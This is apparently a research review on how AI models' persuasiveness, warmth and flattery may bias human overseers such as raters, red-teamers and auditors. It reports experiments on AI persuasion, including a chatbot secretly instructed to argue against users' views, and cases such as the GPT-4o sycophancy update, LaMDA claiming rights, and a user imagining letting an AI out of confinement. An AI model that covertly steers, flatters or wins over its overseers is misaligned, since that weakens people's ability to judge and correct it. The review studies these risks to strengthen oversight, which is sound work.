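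The debaters among the human persuaders had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The table gives the results in points on the 100-point scale.

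| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching lasted about eight hours and let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them. They improved by only about a point, which could be due to chance. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

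Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An auditor who writes a verdict soon after a persuasive conversation is therefore more likely to be swayed by it than one who waits, although nobody in these experiments was judging an AI.

### Information and rapport

The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of *accurate*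 claims accounted for less (75%), and people could barely tell when a partner was getting facts wrong.

However, people also found the slower AI less pleasant to talk to. Their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by 6 to 7 points. This comparison alone can't separate the effect of information from that of rapport.

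Other results make rapport look less important. Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who said they had relied on facts. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, the AI was no longer clearly more persuasive than humans. The number of claims therefore helps explain the AI's advantage, but not why people changed their minds at all. If rapport made human and AI partners more persuasive by the same amount, this analysis would not show it.

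An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested rapport more directly by randomly assigning the AI's strategy. One strategy, deep canvassing, relies on non-judgmental listening and exchanging personal experiences. It worked significantly less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Similarly, in the flood experiment described earlier, adding warmth to fixed arguments made the assistant, if anything, less persuasive.

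These findings don't fit easily with an old idea in psychology, popularised by Robert Cialdini, that people comply more readily with those they like. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, cite decades of research finding that a speaker's likeability, expertise and trustworthiness all influence how persuasive a message is. But techniques for building rapport don't always increase persuasion, even between people. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a large study in which skilled, non-judgmental listening made video conversations no more persuasive.

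They also cite evidence that messages between friends can be unusually effective. An established relationship may therefore matter more than a stranger's friendliness, and only some overseers have anything like one with a model. For a rater who sees each answer once, competence probably matters more than warmth. When Kadambi and colleagues raised a chatbot's competence from the lowest level to the highest, trust rose by 2.3 points out of 7, compared with 0.6 for the same change in warmth.

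Flattery may be an exception. Jones and colleagues found that it was more strongly associated with successful persuasion than any other strategy they examined. This is a correlation, so flattery may have been more common in conversations that were already going well. Flattery is also closer to sycophancy than to warmth.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Persuasion that is weak in one conversation could still add up over many. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 registered voters in three US states. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the researchers' chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version secretly instructed to argue against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.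 Everyone else used an ordinary version, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a $1,500 monthly payment, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the hidden argument may have had no effect on that question. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect.

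The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. This rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were also much shorter, typically with 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

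These results count against the idea that a chatbot can slowly shift people's views through occasional remarks, but they are weaker evidence about frequent remarks. Participants were ranked by how many openings for persuasion their earlier conversations offered, and the top third were no more persuaded than the bottom third. However, the top third averaged only 1.9 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.8 for the bottom third. Participants who trusted the chatbot beforehand seemed to shift slightly more than those who didn't (0.060 versus 0.021 standard deviations), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

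Opinions of a model may also form differently from opinions of a policy. A chatbot can mention basic income only when the subject fits the conversation, but its manner is present in every reply. Voters can hear about a policy from friends and newspapers, while a red-teamer may learn about an unreleased model mainly by talking to it. A friendly manner may also influence people without an argument they could notice and resist. However, a red-teamer sees the model's faults firsthand, which should help keep their opinion accurate.

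During the first four weeks of the trial, before the hidden arguments about basic income began, participants' average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5, and their rating of the experience rose from 3.75 to 3.90. Velez and colleagues had no group that went without the chatbot, so they can't say whether familiarity caused the increases. Participants may instead have learned to use the chatbot better.

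Participants who received the hidden arguments rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, though they trusted it about as much as the control group did. An overseer who senses that a model is steering them might likewise judge it more harshly.

### Liking and attachment over a month

If a model's manner does influence people over time, they may enjoy the model less while growing more attached to it. Psychologists distinguish *liking* an experience, which means enjoying it, from *wanting* it, which means feeling driven to continue. The two usually occur together, but someone can keep returning to a game they no longer enjoy.

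Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the earlier paper on socioaffective alignment, tested this with another team in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). They created five versions of one Llama model, ranging from cold and formal to strongly *relationship-seeking*. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have lived experiences and showed a growing interest in the user. To make the five versions, the researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to relationship-seeking behavior and added or subtracted different amounts of it, which let them control the "dose" more precisely than written instructions would.

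In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of these versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with those that avoided relationships, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Difference shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for relationship-seeking ones |
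| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for relationship-seeking ones |
| How helpful the model was | +0.2 | No significant change |

Liking and wanting diverged somewhat. As the weeks passed, people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and gradually came to like the colder ones more, but they became sadder about conversations ending. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect the approaching end of the trial rather than steadily growing attachment.

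Kirk and colleagues also classified individuals and found that 23% wanted the model more over time while liking it less. Some people would fall into this group by chance because ratings fluctuate. Comparing versions of the model is more informative, and suggests that the relationship-seeking versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people.

Appeal and attachment both peaked at a level of relationship-seeking about halfway between the model's default behavior and the most relationship-seeking version. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was a little over halfway to that peak, so an overseer could encounter a fairly attractive manner even without testing a companion app.

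People liked the relationship-seeking versions more and became more likely, by about 14 points, to see them as a friend than as a tool. But they found them no more helpful, and the confidence interval rules out an advantage of more than about 2 points out of 100. The helpfulness result is some of the better evidence against a broad halo effect, although judging whether a chatbot was helpful is different from judging how serious its faults are.

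The appeal of a friendly manner fades with repeated contact, which gives raters a reason to distrust first impressions. Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings from short encounters overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behavior in the long run. A red-teamer might find a model's friendliness less appealing after several weeks, yet be attached enough to find it harder to recommend withdrawing the model. Asking testers only whether they still enjoy working with a model could miss this attachment.

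In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive one. People who used it longer each day were more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the study, meaning they felt more need for it and more distress without it. The researchers did not assign how long people used it, so dependence could have led to longer use instead.

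People using the expressive voice talked for longer than those using text (6.2 minutes a day versus 4.4). Yet for a given amount of use, they were less dependent, which makes it hard to argue that a more engaging manner always creates attachment. Average daily use barely changed over the four weeks, but the five-minute requirement may have hidden changes in how much people wanted to talk. Fang and colleagues did not compare wanting with liking in their main measures.

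These trials lasted for weeks but involved little contact. Twenty conversations of 5 to 10 minutes total 1 hour 40 minutes to 3 hours 20 minutes, and the average participant in Fang and colleagues' trial spent about two and a half hours with ChatGPT. A red-teamer could exceed either total in a day. We don't know whether full-time contact would strengthen attachment or make the model's appeal fade sooner.

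### How trust changes with experience

People may also come to think more highly of a model's abilities as they get to know it. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Participants felt closer to it each day, rated it more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. Perceived competence rose by about 0.14 points per session, or a little over half a point from the first session to the last.

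The increases were similar whether or not the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, so they don't seem to depend on the chatbot getting to know the user. They could be an early form of leniency, since the chatbot without memory was no more capable on the fifth day than on the first. But people didn't rate the chatbot's answers as more appropriate over time, which suggests that familiarity didn't make every judgment more favorable. Participants may also have become better at asking for advice. Everyone had five sessions, and the analysis covers only those who completed them all, so the study can't establish that repeated contact caused the changes.

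Jones and colleagues found a different pattern when they measured whether people followed an AI's advice. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor. In one experiment, students talked to an AI that was either right or wrong about the first four questions. On the fifth, it always argued against an answer that the student had got right and was very confident about. This is how often students in each group switched to the wrong answer:

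| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers did not detectably reduce the AI's influence. In most of the experiments, trust in the AI began high and fell when feedback exposed errors. An overseer who is new to a model may therefore already be too ready to believe it.

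Rapport may not explain why the AI with a good record was more persuasive, either. Some students received a one-line hint instead of a conversation, and a good record made the hints more persuasive too. This effect was not significantly smaller than in conversation, so students may have learned that the source was usually right. That would be justified trust rather than leniency, although trusting a previously accurate AI still misled students when it was wrong.

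### Trained, paid and warned overseers

An overseer has some protection that most participants lacked, partly from knowing the subject. Jones and colleagues found that students were harder to persuade when they were more confident in their original answer, as were those who enjoy demanding thought. But the table above shows that the same students had been highly confident, and many still gave up a correct answer. Skill at arguing is also different from skill at resisting arguments, and Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments tested debaters only as persuaders.

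A general warning may offer little protection. Jones and colleagues told participants that the advisor might be wrong and that they should think critically. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2% of people chose a promoted product after talking to a chatbot that was pushing it. When people were told about the promotion in advance and the products were labelled "Sponsored", the figure was 55.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A red-teamer's warning might work better because it is more specific: their job is to look for faults. Being paid to find faults might also help, as noted earlier, while a rater's quota could have the opposite effect.

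Quick feedback is the best-supported protection in these experiments. A developer could include tasks with known answers in an overseer's work and reveal the answers soon afterwards. This would be easy for raters but harder for red-teamers looking for unknown faults. An auditor may not learn for months whether a favourable verdict was right.

These studies leave open whether long contact makes an overseer miss faults or judge them less severely. Akbulut and colleagues came closest to testing this. After the fifth session, they offered participants AI suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. People whose chatbot had remembered them accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than people whose chatbot had not. But all of them had spent five days with a chatbot, so the test couldn't isolate the effect of familiarity. Giving the same suggestions to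 newcomers would have partly addressed this, and a version for red-teamers could compare newcomers with people who had tested the same model for months.

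## What research on interviewers shows

Job interviewers are the best-documented human parallel to someone overseeing a friendly AI model. They judge people who are trying to be liked, often under rules meant to keep the judgment fair, and psychologists have studied them for decades. Police officers and survey interviewers, by contrast, build rapport on purpose, because people who feel at ease may tell them more. None of the interviewers in these studies was judging an AI model, and many of the job interviews were practice interviews with students.

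### What a first impression contains

Most job interviews begin with a few minutes of small talk. In *Initial evaluations in the interview*, Barrick, Swider and Stewart (2010) compared interviewers' impressions of candidates after the small talk with their ratings at the end and with real internship offers. Candidates who made a better first impression tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of .42) and more offers (.22). With a correlation of .42, someone in the top half for first impressions has about a 64% chance of finishing in the top half of the ratings, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

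The study separated how competent a candidate seemed from how much the interviewer liked them and felt similar to them. Judgments of competence explained 5% more of the variation in later scores than liking and similarity did alone. This was true whether the scores came from the same interviewer, a different one, or one who had skipped the small talk. Liking and similarity had no significant relationship with other interviewers' judgments. First impressions therefore seem to include some information about the candidate that other people can also pick up, while liking depends mostly on the individual interviewer.

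Agreement between interviewers doesn't prove that they are right, because they could share a bias. *Candidate characteristics driving initial impressions during rapport building* (Barrick, Dustin and colleagues, 2012), a study of 130 mock candidates, found that more extraverted and verbally skilled candidates made better first impressions, even after allowing for job qualifications. Those traits matter more in a sales assistant than in a bookkeeper, but two interviewers could both favour a good talker for either job.

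Competence and liking may also be hard to separate. Yang, Swider and colleagues (2026) pooled 204 samples in *First Impressions at Work* and found that people tend to form one broad impression of a person rather than several distinct ones. Swider explained in HRD's *Your looks matter more than your resume, workplace study finds* that someone who finds a stranger warm will probably think them competent too. The 2010 result depends on telling the two apart statistically, which is difficult when they rise and fall together. Failing to find an effect of liking on other interviewers is also weaker evidence of no effect than a precise estimate near zero.

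These impressions last, with a correlation of .51 between a first impression and the same person's impression at least a month later. The correlation with outcomes such as hiring and performance was about .5 at first and about .3 after a month. As the University of Florida's *First impressions at work drive hiring, promotions* (2026) points out, the analysis can't show that the impressions caused the outcomes. People who impress early may simply be good at their jobs.

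### How small talk affects the score

In *Initial Impressions*, Swider, Barrick and Harris (2016) studied when during an interview first impressions affect the interviewer's scores. Interviewers chatted with 163 accountancy students, recorded their first impressions, then asked each student the same 12 questions and scored every answer. A separate group of experts scored the answers from video without seeing the small talk. The experts' scores served as a baseline, much as a neutral version of a chatbot's answer would.

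Interviewers tended to give students who had made a good first impression higher scores than the experts' scores would predict. The effect was largest on the first few answers and then faded. According to Swider, scores on the last few questions were basically unrelated to the small talk.

The interviewers' first impressions correlated with the experts' scores, so the interviewers learned something from a few minutes of chat about how well the students would answer. *Psychologists have looked into the importance of the pre-interview chitchat* (Fradera, 2016) reports that students with a better "image" (their looks, voice and body language) were especially likely to get inflated scores. But first impressions still predicted the interviewers' scores after the researchers accounted for image, so something else about the conversation mattered.

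An impression that affects only a few answers can still change a decision. If a good impression adds half a point to each of the first four answers and nothing to the other eight, the average score rises by 0.17 points, which could change the outcome for a candidate close to the cutoff. Swider told HRD that some candidates on the edge of the top 20% moved into or out of it this way.

Swider and his co-authors suggest in *Recruitment* that interviewers still ask the first few questions but leave them out of the total, so that those questions absorb the effect of the small talk. However, the effect may have faded in later questions for another reason. Every student answered the questions in the same order, and an outgoing manner may help most on the early ones. Shuffling the questions would show whether position or content made the difference.

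### Manner and later performance

*Impression management* is what candidates do to influence how an interviewer sees them. Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi (2009) combined studies of its effects in *What You See May Not Be What You Get* and found a correlation of .47 with interview ratings but only .15 with later job performance. By the same conversion as before, a candidate in the top half for impression management would have about a 66% chance of an above-average interview rating and a 55% chance of above-average performance. On these figures, interviewers reward impression management far more than its link to job performance justifies.

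A later meta-analysis makes this contrast much less secure. *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017) found that impression management correlated .22 with interview ratings and .24 with performance ratings, so the gap disappeared. The measure of performance is also a problem because it usually comes from a supervisor, whom the employee can court just as a candidate courts an interviewer. Tactics such as praising the supervisor and doing favours correlated .25 with performance ratings, compared with .17 for such tactics in interviews. That comparison is shaky, since a single study seems to have supplied about nine in ten of the employees, but it does suggest that flattery can keep working on someone who knows the flatterer well.

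Impression management isn't always misleading, either. An applicant who accurately describes a relevant skill is managing an impression, and so is one who invents the skill. Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014), in *The Structured Employment Interview*, argue that researchers have been too quick to treat all of it as contamination. They also give separate figures for different tactics in structured interviews, where the employer fixes rules for questions and scoring in advance:

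| Tactic | Correlation with interview rating |
|---|---|
| Self-promotion | .26 |
| Nonverbal, such as smiling and eye contact | .18 |
| Aimed at the interviewer, such as flattery and agreement | .13 |
| Defensive, such as apologies | .12 |

Smiling is the closest of these to a chatbot's warmth, while flattery and agreement are closer to sycophancy. Both kinds of behavior have smaller correlations than talking up one's own abilities. This is another hint that a model's confident claims about its work may be a bigger problem for an overseer than its friendliness. Levashina and colleagues suggest, as an idea for future research, that an interviewer may "catch" a smiling applicant's good mood and score more leniently.

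Real stakes don't clearly protect interviewers from attempts to win them over. Peck and Levashina expected people responsible for a real hire to pay more attention to the answers and less to charm. This held for self-promotion, which correlated with ratings at .28 in mock interviews and .16 in real ones. Tactics aimed at the interviewer, such as flattery, correlated at .15 in mock interviews and .20 in real ones. That difference is too small to show that stakes make flattery more effective, but it gives little reason to expect a professional overseer to resist flattery because the job is serious.

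### Which rules reduce the effect

Structuring interviews reduces the influence of candidates' self-presentation on ratings but doesn't eliminate it. In the 2009 meta-analysis, the correlation between verbal tactics and ratings fell from .27 in loosely structured interviews to .17 in highly structured ones, and the correlation for nonverbal behaviour fell from .40 to .30. Nearly all candidates use some form of impression management even in structured interviews.

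Levashina and colleagues list 15 established rules for structuring an interview, such as asking everyone the same questions, taking notes and using several interviewers. Rules about scoring seem to matter at least as much as rules about questions. Levashina and colleagues describe an experiment by Kutcher and Bragger in which interviewers were biased against overweight applicants. Standardising only the questions reduced the bias, and standardising the scoring as well eliminated it.

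Scoring each answer as it comes may also help. Levashina and colleagues compared studies from before and after 1996. In the older studies, women and members of racial minorities scored slightly lower than other applicants (by 0.20 standard deviations), while the newer ones showed no gap. The interviews had about as many structural rules in both periods, but interviewers in the older studies more often waited until the end to give a rating. This explanation came after the fact, and attitudes to women and minorities also changed over those decades, so it is suggestive at best. Longer interviews may also weaken the effect of self-promotion, because the interviewer has more to go on. In one study, self-promotion had no significant effect on the outcome of long interviews.

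Limiting small talk is the rule most directly aimed at rapport. Levashina and colleagues describe four levels:

1. The employer bans small talk.
2. The employer allows only preplanned small talk, such as a few standard questions.
3. The employer limits the time but not the topics.
4. The employer gives no guidance.

Researchers who reviewed 104 interviews recommend eliminating, minimising or standardising rapport building because it can influence interviewers before the first scored question. They consider it an open question whether this makes interviews more accurate. About 5% of the interviews limited small talk, and none of the 31 real ones did. Interviewers may also resist such limits, since they tend to feel better about interviews that include some rapport building.

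### Rapport as a way to get information

Police interviewers tend to see rapport as a useful tool more than a source of bias. In a survey described in *The impact of rapport on intelligence yield*, 221 UK police interviewers estimated that they use rapport building 87% of the time. US military and federal interrogators rated techniques based on rapport and relationships as their most effective. These are professionals' opinions of their own methods, so experiments are a better guide to whether the methods work.

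In *Rapport building and witness memory* (Nahouli, Dando and colleagues, 2021), 80 adults watched a video of a mock crime and described it to an interviewer a day later. The researchers separately varied behavioural rapport, which was nonverbal, and verbal rapport, which depended on what the interviewer said. Behavioural rapport led people to recall significantly more correct details without making more errors, both when they described the crime freely and when they answered specific questions. Verbal rapport made the free descriptions less accurate.

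An interviewer can therefore be friendly without helping, and perhaps the friendly talk distracted people from remembering. Friendliness is a more serious problem with children, who may go along with whatever a kind adult seems to want. *Effects of interviewer support on children's memory and suggestibility* (2019) describes the ideal atmosphere as "supportive, yet nonsuggestive and unbiased", which means the interviewer makes it easier for a child to speak but doesn't hint at an answer.

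Survey researchers think respondents who like an interviewer may take more care and admit more, or may instead hide something embarrassing. Sun, Conrad and Kreuter (2021), in *The relationship between interviewer-respondent rapport and data quality*, had eight professional interviewers question 125 people, either by video or in person. People who felt more rapport disclosed more on highly sensitive questions, relative to moderately sensitive ones, and were no more likely to skip questions. Respondents felt about as much rapport by video as in person.

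This supports the more hopeful expectation, but the researchers measured rapport rather than assigning it, and people who are willing to talk about private matters may also get on more easily with an interviewer. More disclosure isn't always more accurate either, although people are usually more tempted to hide embarrassing facts than to invent them.

Rapport is easy to produce. In *The effects of rapport building on information disclosure in virtual interviews*, a thesis experiment with 94 people, some participants met an interviewer who smiled, showed empathy and made the conversation personal. Others met one who spoke in a flat tone and did none of this. Participants with the friendly interviewer reported 1.47 standard deviations more rapport, a very large effect for one video call. It is harder to say how much extra information rapport produces in general, because studies create rapport,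 measure it and define disclosure in different ways. Gabbert et al. (2020) catalogued these differences across 35 studies in *Exploring the Use of Rapport in Professional Information-Gathering*.

### Gathering evidence and scoring it

The two bodies of research are compatible, because rapport can help an interviewer gather evidence and also bias the scoring of that evidence. A detective wants a witness to talk, and judging the account can come later. A job interviewer usually gathers and scores evidence at the same time, so the rapport that relaxes a candidate can also raise the candidate's score.

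Peck and Levashina's meta-analysis allows a rough test, because the interviewer whom the candidate was trying to impress gave the rating in some studies and an observer gave it in others. The table shows the correlation between impression management and the rating, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Tactics | Interviewer gives the rating | Observer gives the rating |
|---|---|---|
| All | .27 (.19 to .35) | .11 (−.06 to .29) |
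| Focused on the candidate, such as self-promotion | .30 (.21 to .40) | .13 (−.19 to .46) |
| Focused on the interviewer, such as flattery | .21 (.09 to .33) | .09 (.04 to .13) |

The tactics influenced observers less than half as much as they influenced interviewers. Peck and Levashina suggest that someone who has to ask questions, keep a conversation going and give a score has little attention left for telling charm from substance. They had also considered that an active listener might be better at filtering out charm, but the results contradicted this.

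The evidence is weaker than the averages make it look. Judging by the published intervals, the gap is about 1.6 standard errors for all tactics and about 1.8 for flattery, so either could be due to chance. Only eight studies used observers, and the candidates in those studies seem to have used fewer of these tactics. No experiment in the comparison had interviewers and observers judge the same interviews. The 2016 study came closer by having experts score the same answers on video, and the interviewers' scores were more closely related to the small talk than the experts' scores were.

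Peck and Levashina propose that one person ask the questions and another give the score if an employer considers impression management a source of error. Tests of a model could be split the same way, but a separate scorer would not make up for questions that an interviewer who likes the candidate never asks. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Job Interviews, Earlier in the Day May Be Better* describes research in which interviewers who made small talk tended to reach decisions more quickly. This hints that rapport could lead interviewers to stop looking sooner, but they may instead have made small talk with candidates who were easy to judge.

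Raters mostly score, so rapport can bias their scores without helping them gather evidence. Red-teamers do gather evidence, but they often grade its seriousness too. Their work also has no fixed list of questions, so it resembles an unstructured interview, where impression management has the most effect.

### Where the parallel with AI fails

In the 2010 study, one interviewer's liking for a candidate did not carry over to the next interviewer. If liking is personal, a company can largely cancel it out by averaging several interviewers' scores. Averaging wouldn't remove a preference that raters share, such as the preference for friendly answers in some of the vote records.

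Training may also make a model better at winning people over than any job candidate. Peck and Levashina found that impression management correlated with ratings at .36 for people already in work and .15 for students, and they suggest that it is a learned skill. A working adult might attend a few dozen interviews in a lifetime, while a model's training can draw on many thousands of ratings.

Interviews and chatbot conversations also differ in timing. In the 2016 study, the small talk ended before the formal questions began, so the first impression had time to wear off. A chatbot can open every reply with a compliment, so discarding the first few exchanges may do little to reduce a red-teamer's bias. However, the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues found that a relationship-seeking manner became less engaging over time.

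First impressions of job candidates are partly accurate because verbal skill varies between candidates and reflects abilities that some jobs need. Leading chatbots are nearly all fluent, so fluency is a poor guide to which one has made a mistake. But raters can often check an answer directly, whereas interviewers have to predict how someone will perform in a future job. Raters are more like interviewers when they score answers on subjects they don't know.

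The police studies are even further from testing a model. They measure how an interviewer's friendliness affects a witness, whereas the worry about oversight is that the model's friendliness affects the overseer. Rapport can also make it easier for a witness who may be frightened or ashamed to speak, but there is no good reason to assume that it would lead a model to reveal its faults in the same way. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a model's behaviour can still change with the user's tone, so a red-teamer should probably try both friendly and hostile conversations.

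Unlike other people who oversee AI models, auditors get much of their evidence from people. An auditor who interviews a developer's engineers wants them to admit what went wrong, and research on police and survey interviews suggests that some rapport will help. But the auditor then has to decide whether the company meets the standard, and research on job interviews suggests that the same rapport could make the auditor more lenient. Most of these studies looked at strangers meeting once, so they can't show what happens when an auditor returns to the same company year after year, as factory inspectors and financial auditors often do.

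## Reports from people who test AI models

Research on interviewers can only suggest how people who oversee AI might behave. A few people who have tested models, or worked closely with them, have described their own experience, and researchers have interviewed red-teamers about the job. A single case can show that something happens, but not how often, because people who test a chatbot for months and feel nothing in particular rarely publish an account of it. It is also weak evidence about causes, since nobody can know how the same person would have reacted to a colder model. Testers who probed a little less because they liked a model may be missing from the record altogether, since they would have nothing dramatic to report and might not know they had done it.

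### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

The best-known case is that of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose task was to test LaMDA, the company's conversational model, for prejudice. This work was red-teaming, or close to it. He asked LaMDA questions to see, for instance, whether its answers revealed a bias against certain religions, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'...* (2022).

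Lemoine wrote that over the previous six months LaMDA had been "incredibly consistent" about what it wanted and what it believed its rights were, SCIFI.radio reported. He said it wanted Google to acknowledge it as an employee rather than as property. *The Curious Case of LaMDA, the AI that Claimed to Be Sentient* (Story, 2022) describes his account that LaMDA wanted researchers to seek its consent, and his view that it was probably both sentient and a person.

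Lemoine and a collaborator took their evidence to a Google vice president. Their internal document, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, said that nobody could yet answer the question definitively but that people should take it seriously. Google replied that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed the claim and that the evidence didn't support it. When Lemoine published a transcript in June 2022, the company put him on leave, and it later fired him. In a Twitter post that Dazed reproduced, he described the transcript as a discussion with "one of my coworkers". In a later interview with Futurism, he said he still believed that LaMDA was sentient.

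Lemoine (2022) explains that he and his collaborator joined several chat sessions into one published transcript and edited some of their own prompts for readability, but never LaMDA's replies. They began by asking whether LaMDA would like to work with them on a project. Lemoine later told it that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. A tester trying to disprove the claim would also have asked the opposite question, because a model that tends to accept a question's premise would sound equally sincere both times. A friendly interviewer can mislead a child witness in much the same way. The edits also matter, because a small change in a prompt can change the answer.

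An overseer can therefore end up advocating for the model they were assigned to test. It's less clear that rapport was the cause. LaMDA's claims about itself may have persuaded Lemoine without his liking it much, or he may have started with beliefs that made sentience seem plausible. It's also unclear whether he became lenient. Someone who thinks a model is a person can still report that it is prejudiced, and there is no record of whether Lemoine judged LaMDA's answers about religion less strictly as the months passed. Other people at Google tested LaMDA too, but without knowing how many there were or how they felt about the model, we can't use this case to estimate how often this happens.

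### An attached user who knew the technology

Kirk and colleagues discuss a second case, made public in 2023, in their paper on socioaffective alignment. A pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong understood how language models work and had been scornful of them, but fell in love with a chatbot that played a character after talking to it for several days. The writer thought that if it had been a truly powerful AI, they might have been unable to resist letting it out of confinement.

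The writer was a user, and nobody had asked them to evaluate the chatbot. But they imagined deciding whether to let an AI system out, and overseers may face that decision. The case also suggests that attachment can form within days, far faster than Lemoine's six months, even in someone who would have expected to resist it. Most people don't react so strongly. In the month-long trial described earlier, attachment grew only modestly, though the daily conversations were short. The character the writer talked to also had a personality designed to appeal, which a model under test may not have.

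### Testers who disliked a model that users liked

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests the opposite. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. Its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how different groups had judged the update before launch.

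OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small share of users and comparing their behaviour with other users'. These users seemed to like it, based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. In-house experts, who spend significant time talking to each new model before launch, also tried the update. They are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec, OpenAI's written standard for how its models should behave, and some of them said the update "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's automated tests looked good but did not check for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh a vague complaint against favourable numbers. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

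The hands-on testers were less lenient than the users, so close contact with a model doesn't always soften people's judgment. But unlike the users, the testers had a written standard to compare the model with, knew its earlier versions, and had the job of noticing problems. They weren't trying to break the model, since OpenAI treats red-teaming as a separate check. The post-mortem gives no figure for how many testers had doubts, but the change in tone and style bothered some of them. They reported a fault without quite recognising what it was, which made the report easier to overrule.

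The users' approval was also poor evidence because similar feedback had helped shape the update. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a new reward signal in training, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If users tend to reward agreement, training on their votes makes the model more agreeable, and the same tendency then raises its score in the test. An A/B test that measures the same kind of approval can't reveal this problem, however many people take part.

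Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers, though that is easier to say afterwards. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, notes that odd models are common during development and that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with one, so relying on people's impressions feels risky. The testers caught this fault, but the post-mortem gives no count of how often they had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. We therefore can't tell from this case whether they are good at telling faulty models from sound ones or simply quick to object.

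OpenAI has since said that it will give such testing more weight and block a launch over problems with a model's personality even when the quantitative results are good. This should help if testers remain as critical as they were in April 2025. But if they become fond of a model, their leniency will also have more influence on what the company releases.

### Interviews with red-teamers

Interview studies cover more people than case reports, though still not many. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work at technology companies, at universities or on government projects. More than half had under a year's experience. The interviews typically lasted about 46 minutes and covered participants' daily work, testing strategies, emotional reactions to harmful content, and relations with colleagues.

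Several participants described pressure to go easy that came from other people rather than from the models. One participant's red team faced a larger "blue team", the group that defends the system. On the fifth day of testing, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. Another participant's team found that it could interfere with the sensors behind a weather-prediction system, and furious managers ordered the team to stop the attacks. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers. Red-teaming often happened just before release, when fixing a deep flaw would be expensive, so managers had a reason to prefer a short list of faults.

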